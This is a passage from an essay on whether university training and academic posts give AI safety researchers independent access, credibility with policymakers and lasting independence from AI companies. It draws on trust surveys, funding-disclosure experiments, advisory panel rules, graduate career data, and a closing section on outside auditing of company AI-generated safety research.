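A professor could work as an embedded evaluator if a company let her in, but she would need leave from teaching to work inside OpenAI for as long as Apollo's staff. A doctoral student would have to interrupt her own project, and OpenAI's confidentiality rules might keep some of her results out of her thesis. A university could more easily lend one or two specialists to a nonprofit's team, though the company would still control access. The UK institute's staff joined Princeton's team in much the same way for the study of AI agents.

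Even when a company gives a few evaluators generous access, everyone else has to trust what those evaluators report. Vishwarupe and colleagues regard Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, as the most cooperative case of disclosure they could find. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK institute and CETaS, a British research centre on technology and security, made independent evaluations. But Anthropic removed key parts of the risk assessment before publication and relied heavily on its own methods, so other researchers could not reproduce the main safety findings.

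They propose to use peer review to open up more of this evidence. Under their plan, NeurIPS would require authors who claim that an advanced model is safe enough to list each such claim and the evidence behind it. They would then have three options:

- **Publish the evidence**, including the test questions, code and scoring rules. This would be the normal rule.
- **Show it in private** to a confidential panel or approved auditors, if publication would be dangerous, and publish a summary.
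- **Limit the claim**, if even a private review is impossible. The authors could describe what they did, but could not use it to argue that the model was safe to release.

Academics could then check some confidential evidence without joining a company or negotiating separately with it. They would be using a power they already have, since university researchers do much of the reviewing for NeurIPS. But the rule would apply only to papers that companies chose to submit, so a company could avoid the scrutiny by announcing on its own website that its model was safe.

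## Do policymakers and the public trust academics more than company researchers?

A researcher who finds a fault in a company's model still has to persuade someone to do something about it. Supporters of universities expect officials and voters to believe her more readily than they would believe the company. They could mean any of three things:

- People trust her, in the sense that they expect her to tell the truth or act in the public interest.
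- Officials consult her, for example by inviting her to testify or to sit on a committee.
- Her advice changes a decision, so that a government does something it would not otherwise have done.

Professors may have the public's trust but no access to ministers. A minister may invite a company's chief executive because he controls the technology, while doubting much of what he says. A committee may hear from both professors and executives without changing how its members vote.

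Transformer argues that peer review, credentials and years of training earn scientists a great deal of public trust, and that AI safety researchers gave up this inherited legitimacy when they built their own institutions. The article cites a survey of public confidence in scientists, which is good evidence that the public trusts them but can't show whether a legislator would take a professor's advice.

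### What people say about scientists and companies

Three recent surveys come close to comparing trust in academics with trust in AI companies. Kennedy and Kikuchi (2026), in *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?*, report the latest results from Pew, an American polling organisation. University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) covers 47 countries. Anthropic (2026) surveyed Americans aged 16 and over through the polling company YouGov.

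| Survey | Place, date and sample | Confidence in the group nearest to academics | Confidence in companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy and Kikuchi | United States, October 2025, 5,111 people | Scientists, 77% | Business leaders, 37% |
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | Advanced economies, November 2024 to January 2025, part of a sample of 48,340 | Universities and research institutions, about 80% | Big technology companies, 64% |
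| Anthropic | United States, November and December 2025, 51,993 people | Independent experts, 43% | AI companies, 15% |

Companies come second in every row, but none of the questions is quite the one that matters here.

Pew Research Center (2026) asked how much confidence people had in groups including scientists and business leaders "to act in the best interests of the public". For scientists, 28% had a great deal of confidence and 49% had a fair amount, a total of 77%. Many scientists work for companies, and very few business leaders run AI companies, so the question compares scientists with executives, not academics with company researchers. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind might benefit from the public's respect for scientists as much as a professor does.

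The Melbourne survey measured people's confidence in universities to develop and use AI in the public interest. Someone could trust a university to use AI well in its hospital and have no opinion about its criticism of OpenAI. The percentages also include people who chose "moderate", the middle of a five-point scale. In emerging economies the gap between universities and companies almost disappears, with 84% confident in big technology companies and at most 88% in universities. Stanford HAI cautions that online surveys like this one over-represent young, urban and educated people in those countries, though the Melbourne researchers say that differences between countries remain after controlling for age and education.

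Anthropic asked whom people trusted to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. "Independent experts" got almost three times as much support as AI companies, which ranked last among the institutions listed. The federal government and international bodies each got 20%. Anthropic had no obvious reason to want this result, so its role in the survey is not a major concern. But an independent expert could be a professor, an employee of METR or a retired engineer. The result suggests that people value independence from AI companies, but it doesn't show whether a university provides that independence better than a nonprofit does.

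People may also think less of scientists who work on AI than of scientists in general. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, asked 1,716 American adults in February 2025 to rate both groups from 1 to 5. On trustworthiness, AI scientists scored 2.97 and scientists in general 3.56. The gap was smaller on competence (3.65 against 3.91), so people seem to doubt AI scientists' motives more than their ability. AI scientists got their lowest score, 2.33, on whether their work avoids unintended consequences. Walter and colleagues did not ask about employers. If people assume AI scientists work at technology companies, professors might score better, but the public might also blame professors for what the companies do.

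Trust in scientists also varies by political party. In the Pew survey, 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans had confidence in scientists. Democrats were most likely to credit colleges and universities with large contributions to American science (71%), whereas Republicans were most likely to credit private companies (56%). *Public perception of scientists* cites earlier research in which conservatives liked scientific research but disliked the scientific community. A university post could therefore make some legislators trust a witness less. AI has been less divisive so far. Walter and colleagues found that liberals rated AI scientists only 0.28 points higher than conservatives did across all their questions, compared with 0.85 for scientists in general.

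Many Americans accept company money in AI research. In an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults, 52% supported industry funding for AI research and 46.5% supported federal funding (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*). People may prefer that companies pay instead of taxpayers. The survey did not ask whether they would believe the results, so those who support industry funding may still doubt the findings. Gallup (2026) found that Americans have become less likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly, so a company's name on a study may hurt its credibility more now than a year or two ago.

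### What happens when readers see who paid

Surveys record what people say about groups in general, but an experiment can test whether people judge the same study differently when it is given a different funder. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues published the best-known experiment of this kind in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2012.

Researchers wrote summaries of imaginary trials of three imaginary drugs. Each summary described a trial of high, medium or low quality. It also identified the funder as a drug company or the National Institutes of Health, or omitted the funder. The researchers assigned these versions at random, and 269 American physicians rated the trials.

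The physicians were much more willing to prescribe a drug after a good trial than after a poor one. But at every level of quality, they were less willing to prescribe it if a company had funded the trial. The odds that they would prescribe a drug were about half as high when a company had paid for the trial as when the National Institutes of Health had. For instance, if 50 physicians in 100 would prescribe the drug after the publicly funded trial, about 34 would do so after an otherwise identical trial funded by a company.

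This is good evidence that expert readers can trust a study less because of its funder when they see the name and everything else is equal. The journal's editor, Jeffrey Drazen, argued that readers should instead judge a trial by its design and data. A physician who ignores a well-run trial because a company paid for it may deny her patients a useful drug. Policymakers could make the same mistake by ignoring a sound company study of a model's faults.

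Other experiments found weaker evidence that industry funding lowers trust. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists read about a trial of a fictitious antipsychotic drug, and those who learned that industry had funded it judged it about as credible and relevant as the others did. They were more critical when the trial had a positive result. Psychiatrists with more scientific experience found the trial less credible, while those who saw drug company representatives or took company money found it more credible. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a trial with three groups of general practitioners found no evidence that disclosure greatly changed their confidence in a study's conclusions, though there could still be a small effect. The American physicians also reacted most strongly to the contrast between a company and a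 respected public agency, and less to the contrast between a company and no named funder.

This evidence may not apply directly to legislators. Physicians learn to read trials, but most legislators can't judge whether a test of a language model is any good. They might therefore rely more on who funded the test, or they might never find out who did. They usually hear from someone in person, so the speaker's manner and reputation matter a lot. Legislators also have interests of their own. A physician gains little by believing a drug company, but a legislator may want an AI company to build a data centre in her district, or may already have promised voters that she would rein in the industry.

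The experiments also varied who paid for the research, not who employed the researcher. Professors run many company-funded trials. If Kesselheim's physicians are typical, a professor who discloses a grant from an AI company could lose some of the credibility that her post gives her. If the Dutch psychiatrists are typical, she would lose little. She could then be less independent than people believe, which would benefit her and the company but harm anyone relying on her advice.

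### Independence in official advice

Governments sometimes write rules about who may advise them on AI. These rules are better evidence of whom officials are willing to consult than opinion polls are. Three recent bodies have handled company ties quite differently.

The European Union's rule is the strictest. Article 68 of its AI Act creates a scientific panel to help officials supervise general-purpose models. Members must have current expertise, be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and publicly declare their interests. When the European Commission advertised up to 60 places in 2025, it asked for a doctorate in a relevant field or equivalent experience. The panel can formally alert the EU's AI Office to a model it suspects of posing a serious risk across the Union. The Commission can also appoint panel members to evaluate a model and require the company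 to provide access, so a professor on the panel could see evidence that the company would not have shared voluntarily.

The United Nations does not bar company employees from its scientific panel on AI, but it limits the influence of any one company. The General Assembly set up the panel in August 2025 with 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation.

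More than 30 governments back the International AI Safety Report, and more than 100 experts contributed to its 2026 edition. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, whose nonprofit, LawZero, builds AI systems. Company staff have commented on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what the report says.

Only the European panel makes independence from AI companies a condition of membership. None of the three requires a university job, so an employee of a nonprofit could in principle contribute to any of them. Academics are natural candidates because they have relevant expertise and often do not work in the industry. However, the European rule would exclude a professor with a part-time job at Google and admit an independent researcher with no such tie. The rule is less clear about a professor whose students are funded by a company's grant, because Article 68 does not list the ties that disqualify someone.

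A panel with independence rules can still fail to win a government's trust. In February 2026, the General Assembly voted 117 to two in favour of the UN panel's members. The United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, voted against. American officials objected to the UN's role in governing AI, and better conflict-of-interest rules would not have addressed that objection.

### Who gets to speak to governments

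Company leaders can reach governments without a place on a scientific panel. In September 2026 Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, briefed the UN Security Council. In September 2025 the Council had heard from two professors, Bengio and Yejin Choi of Stanford. At its first meeting on AI, in July 2023, it heard from Jack Clark of Anthropic and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Diplomats evidently want to hear from both companies and academics.

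Policymakers may want different things from academics and company researchers. Altman can tell the Council what his company's unreleased models do and promise to delay one. Bengio can do neither, but he can call a company's promise inadequate without risking an employer's business. Policymakers may therefore invite a chief executive more for his power than for his credibility. Anthropic's own survey found that only 15% of Americans trust AI companies' judgement, and the fact that governments keep consulting these companies anyway suggests that credibility isn't the main reason.

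Academics and company scientists sometimes speak jointly, as in a paper they signed in September 2026. The professors make such a paper look less like lobbying, and the company scientists make it look better informed. Having both probably helps persuade policymakers, but it's then hard to tell whose names persuaded them. A joint paper is also limited to what the company scientists are willing and allowed to sign.

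It is hard to show that academics' advice changed a government's decision, because nobody can see what the government would have done without it. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and so did Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who had co-founded an AI company. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, although the academics Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell had supported it.

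Newsom then asked Li and two others, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, to lead a report on how the state should regulate advanced AI. The report, published in June 2025, recommended more openness from companies, protection for whistleblowers and reporting of dangerous incidents. A bill called SB 53 drew on these recommendations, and Newsom signed it that September.

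Three of the most eminent academics in the field had failed to save the first bill, yet a report led largely by academics helped shape the second, SB 53. The governor had other concerns about the first bill, including its effect on an industry important to California. He had chosen the people who wrote the later report, one of whom had agreed with him about the first bill. The report also recommended milder rules, which companies found easier to accept, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Academic advice therefore probably influenced the details of the law, but the governor largely chose which academics he heard.

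Policymakers paid attention to social media research with company ties, which suggests that they don't necessarily seek out independent work. Being close to policymakers also matters. The UK AI Security Institute's chief scientist advised on the Seoul Commitments from inside the government, and few professors get such a chance.

### What credibility a new graduate would have

The academics in these examples are nearly all senior. Bengio, Hinton, Russell, Li and Choi were well known for their research long before most governments took an interest in AI's dangers. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about those dangers, and people listened because he had helped invent the technology through decades of research, some of it at Google. A recent graduate with a university post and the same opinions would not have received front-page coverage.

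O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, describe a public debate that a few powerful voices dominate. They surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers to find out whether that debate, or technology companies' priorities, reflected what researchers in general think. If a few people dominate the debate, training another hundred safety researchers will add little to it for years. Krueger's "bully pulpit" belongs mostly to professors, and few of the new researchers will become professors.

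Technical knowledge can take junior people further in work that gets less publicity. Several doctoral students, including Shayne Longpre and Stephen Casper at MIT and Sayash Kapoor at Princeton, helped write the first full International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025. All three had already done research on how to evaluate AI systems or hold companies to account. Governments were unlikely to invite the students to brief ministers alone, but ministers' advisers read their work. Bengio's name and government backing gave it a standing the students could not have given it themselves.

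A doctorate also helps with formal requirements. It meets the European panel's educational standard, though the Commission also wanted evidence of scientific impact, and a new graduate may have little. A graduate who went to METR or a government institute would keep her credential, her technical skill and her distance from the companies. She would lose the university's name, which matters to some audiences, though it may matter less in Washington than it used to. If she joined OpenAI instead, she would keep the credential and the skill and would probably learn more about advanced models than any professor, but she would be speaking for a company that sells those models if she told a legislative committee that one of them was safe.

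## Do people trained in universities stay independent?

A funder can pay for a student's doctorate, but the student decides where to work afterwards. If she joins an AI company, she gives up much of the freedom that was the reason to train her in a university. Academic independence therefore justifies funding doctorates only if enough graduates stay outside the companies, or if their work as students or what they retain from their training is worth the money anyway.

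### Where graduates go

Most new AI doctoral graduates take jobs in industry. Of the 442 who went into industry, academia or government in the United States and Canada in 2024, 288 (65%) chose industry, according to Stanford HAI. Industry's share was about half in 2010 and peaked at 77% in 2022. From 2022 to 2024, the number entering industry barely changed, while the number entering academia rose from 79 to 145. Stanford HAI describes industry's share as flat in its summary, but its chart shows that the share fell while the number stayed flat.

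This supports the case for university training, but many first academic jobs are temporary research posts, and some of those 145 people will probably join companies later. Computing as a whole shows no such shift. According to CRA, 61.4% of American computing doctorates with known jobs went into industry in 2025, compared with 60.4% in 2020.

"Industry" also covers far more than AI companies. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) tracks about 150,000 computer science researchers worldwide through their online career profiles. Of those who finished doctorates in 2020, 53% worked in industry three years later, but only 11% worked for six big technology firms (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft). For 2005 graduates, the figures were 39% and 5%. Over the same period, the share in tenure-track jobs fell from 26% to 15%.

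A graduate who leaves academia for a bank doesn't depend on an AI company, but she probably isn't doing safety research either. Safety graduates may be more likely than other graduates to join AI companies, because few other firms pay for safety research.

Data on where safety fellows work after graduating could settle this, but they are hard to find. The Future of Life Institute, for example, offers fellowships for doctorates on existential risk from AI. They cover five years of tuition, a $40,000 annual stipend in the United States, Britain and Canada, and $10,000 for research expenses. A funder spending more than $200,000 on each student could, at little extra cost, ask where she works one, five and ten years after graduating.

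Success at publishing seems to make students more likely to join large companies. Miserocchi and colleagues studied about 18,000 authors who first submitted a paper to ICLR between 2017 and 2020. ICLR publishes reviews of both accepted and rejected papers, so the researchers could compare accepted authors with rejected authors who had similar ratings and careers. Acceptance raised an author's chance of moving to one of the six firms by about 3 percentage points after one year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. The effect was largest for students and postdoctoral researchers. Among students, acceptance made only men more likely to join these firms, but it made women more likely to get tenure-track jobs.

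The study has not been peer-reviewed, and it covers the years before chatbots transformed the industry. But its result makes sense, because companies and university hiring committees read the same conference papers. A fellowship that picks the students with the best publications may also pick the ones companies most want to hire.

### How many independent years a doctorate provides

Suppose 100 students each spend five years on a doctorate, and 70 of them then join AI companies permanently. Over ten years, the group spends 500 years (100 × 5) as students and 150 years (30 × 5) in later jobs outside the companies. The doctorate accounts for 77% of these 650 independent years.

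More generally, if a share *q* of graduates join companies and the funder looks *H* years ahead, each student provides on average 5 + (1 − *q*)(*H* − 5) independent years. The table gives the total for 100 students and the percentage of those years that falls within the doctorate.

| Share who join companies | Over 10 years | Over 20 years | Over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 750 (67%) | 1,250 (40%) | 1,750 (29%) |
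| 70% | 650 (77%) | 950 (53%) | 1,250 (40%) |
| 90% | 550 (91%) | 650 (77%) | 750 (67%) |

A funder planning over ten years is mainly paying for work that people do as students, even if only half of them join companies. It should worry less about graduates' careers than about whether students have good advisers and useful projects. Over 30 years, keeping graduates out of the companies matters much more. Reducing the share who join from 90% to 50% would add 1,000 independent years.

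People also move in and out of industry. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to American wage records up to 2021. About 70% of those who left universities for industry were still there five years later. If the same were true of the 70 graduates in the example, about 21 would leave industry within five years. In the other direction, 6.6% of academic AI researchers under 40 left universities in 2021, up from 4.4% in 2010. At the 2021 rate, about nine of the 30 who had stayed outside industry would join it within five years.

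These rates are only a rough guide. Akcigit and colleagues count any job outside a university as industry, so a professor who moves to METR is counted as leaving for industry. Their academic group also includes some doctoral students, who may leave simply because they graduate.

The calculation also counts a year of a first-year student's work as equal to a year of a professor's. But a first-year student takes courses, is still learning to recognise a good idea and often works on whatever her adviser suggests. She also takes up some of the adviser's time. A professor can set the direction of a whole group, and legislators are much more likely to listen to him.

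If the five years of a doctorate are worth 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of an experienced researcher's year, each doctorate counts as 2.5 years. With 70 graduates joining companies, this weighting lowers the share of independent work done within the doctorate from 77% to 63% when counted over ten years, and from 53% to 36% over 20. The weights are guesses, but any sensible weights would make later careers more important than they are in the simple count.

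The gain in independent years also depends on where these people would have worked without the doctorate. If 40 of the 100 would have spent the whole ten years at nonprofits, the doctorates add only 250 independent years. However, *Why you shouldn't do a PhD*, which mostly argues against doctorates, points out that a safety organisation would probably have filled the job a doctoral student would have taken with another safety researcher. A safety student who takes a doctoral place may displace someone with no interest in the subject. If so, the field gains more from the doctorates than the 250-year figure suggests.

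### What graduates take with them

Adam Gleave, who recommends doctorates for the research judgement they build, thinks a student with a hands-off adviser has time to try two or more ambitious and risky lines of research. His own career is the kind a funder might hope for. Open Philanthropy listed him in 2022 as a fifth-year doctoral student at Berkeley and one of its AI fellows, and he founded FAR.AI, which now employs other researchers outside the AI companies. But funders chose him because he was already promising, so we can't tell from his success how much the doctorate contributed.

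Gleave also admits that a doctorate does little to teach students whether a result matters for safety. They may have to learn that from nonprofits, companies or safety conferences. *Why you shouldn't do a PhD* argues that people can become researchers without a doctorate, and notes that the leaders of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degrees. It also argues that weekly meetings with a busy supervisor are often a slow way to learn. But it agrees with Gleave that being free to pursue one's own ideas, and watch some of them fail, is a good way to develop judgement.

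A researcher with good judgement may improve a company's safety research, which is valuable if the company acts on it. But good judgement doesn't give the researcher permission to publish an embarrassing result. A graduate who joins Google DeepMind could therefore count as a success for a funder who wants safer models, but not for one who wants outside scrutiny.

Researchers publish much less after they move from a university to a company. Akcigit and colleagues compared AI researchers who left universities with similar ones who moved between universities, from three years before the move to three years after it. Those who left published about 65% fewer papers a year than expected from the comparison, and were granted over six times as many patents. Miserocchi and colleagues, using different records, found that publications had fallen by 57% five years after researchers joined one of the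 six firms, relative to those who took tenure-track jobs, and that AI papers alone had fallen by 46%.

To attract an employer, some researchers may have published more than usual just before moving, which would exaggerate the decline. Safety teams may also publish more than other company researchers. On the other hand, the wage records end in 2021, before the stricter publication rules that researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind have described, and such rules can keep even university-trained researchers from publishing.

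A company that restricts publication probably also makes it harder for its researchers to return to a university, because a hiring committee can judge a published paper more easily than a confidential project. Miserocchi and colleagues found that company researchers who published were more likely than others to move to academia in the following year. The data don't show that publishing caused the move, since people planning to return may publish more.

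Higher pay in industry also makes it harder to return to a university. AI researchers who left universities gained 63% more in earnings than those who moved between universities. By 2021, the top 1% earned about $1.9 million a year in industry and $392,000 in academia. A doctorate keeps open the option of becoming a professor, but someone with a mortgage based on a company salary may not be able to afford the pay cut.

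### Professors who also work for companies

Some people who stay in universities also work for companies. Yann LeCun gave up full-time academic work at New York University to become the first director of Meta's AI research. Fei-Fei Li took leave from Stanford to lead AI work at Google Cloud. Li has since returned to Stanford and advised governments, but anyone who measured independence by counting professors would have counted her as independent even while she worked at Google.

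Akcigit and colleagues found that 11.5% of academic AI researchers held more than one job in 2017–2021, up from 9.9% in 2001–2016. Second jobs in industry provided 7.6% of their earnings, up from 6.3%. Not every second job is with an AI company. The wage records miss most consulting fees and can't show how many professors own shares in AI companies or sit on their advisory boards.

The terms of these ties matter more than the job titles. A professor who works two days a week for a company may need its approval to publish anything based on what she learns there. If she also studies the company's models, she lacks academic independence in that part of her research. A paid adviser may be free to publish but may lose her fee if the company dislikes the result. A professor who owns shares in the company has a conflict of interest, but the company can't take the shares away because she criticised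 it, unless her contract makes her wait to receive them.

Suppose a start-up has granted a university adviser $400,000 in shares. She has received a quarter of them and will receive the rest over three years if the company keeps her on. Publishing a paper critical of the company could lose her the remaining $300,000, even if nobody threatened her university job. A funder could ask advisers to disclose such arrangements before giving them students, and pay for an independent second supervisor when a student plans to evaluate the company involved.

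### A student who starts in 2027

A student who starts in autumn 2027 has to apply by about December 2026 and would finish a five-year doctorate in 2032. Whether that is too late depends on when AI overtakes human researchers, and forecasts made in 2026 differ by decades.

In January, David Krueger warned that AI would surpass human intelligence in roughly five years, or around early 2031, when she would still be a student. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a median expert date of 2050, assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives before 2100. Its definition requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

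If Krueger's forecast is right, 100 students starting in 2027 would provide about 330 years of independent research before AI overtook people, all of them during their doctorates. If AI overtakes people in 2050 instead, and 70 of the 100 join companies, they would provide about 1,040 years (500 as students and 540 afterwards). Someone who thought the two dates equally likely would expect 685 years of independent research, three quarters of them from the 2050 case.

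But a year of work just before AI overtakes people may be worth much more than a year in the 2040s, because governments and companies might then be making decisions that nobody could later reverse. A funder who takes the fast forecast seriously has good reason to spend some money on people who can start now, even if students would provide most of the expected years of work.

The value of the training also depends on how much time is left to use it. One participant in the discussion of Gleave's essay suggested that a doctorate might plausibly triple the quality of someone's research. If so, a student who produced nothing useful during a five-year doctorate would need 7.5 years from its start to match what she would have done without it, because 2.5 years of work at triple value equal 7.5 years of ordinary work. If the doctorate only doubled the value of her research, she would need ten years.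 A student starting in 2027 would therefore catch up in about 2035 or 2037. Counting useful work during the doctorate would bring those dates forward, but not to 2031 unless she did most of her best work as a student.

*You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, a post from late 2024, partly answers the concern about short timelines by noting that a student can leave if a more urgent job comes up. A doctorate also gives her steady funding, freedom and a credential that governments value. The option to leave makes a doctorate less risky for her but riskier for the funder, because the student years are the most dependable part of the independent time. If 20 of the 100 students left for companies after two years, the group would lose 60 student-years, and companies would probably hire some of the most capable people first.

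### Checking automated safety research

AI may be doing much of a company's safety research before a student who starts in 2027 graduates. Outside researchers would then be less useful for producing ordinary results, since a company could run thousands of experiments while a student ran one, but they could become more useful for checking the company's results. A company that wants to release a model has a reason to accept reassuring research from its own AI systems, and a fault in those systems could affect every study they carry out.

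The evidence so far suggests that human judgement still matters here. Poor judgement held back the AI agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested, and METR and Redwood reported a similar problem with theirs. But both cases involved 2026 models, so they are weak evidence about 2032.

A few outside experts could still check a large body of research by examining a random sample of it. Suppose a company's AI systems write 1,000 safety reports a month, and an expert needs two working days to examine each one. Ten experts could check about 100 a month. If one report in ten had a serious fault, they could expect to find about ten faulty reports in a random 100, enough to show that the company had a problem. They might find none if the company chose which reports they saw.

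The value of outside checkers would depend heavily on access, which a doctorate doesn't provide. They would also need tools the company doesn't control, because an expert who used the company's own model to check its research might miss faults that the model and the research share. If AI eventually judges research better than any human expert, a person trained in a university may add little by reading the reports herself. She could still choose which reports to sample, run a different developer's model on them and publish the result without the company's approval.
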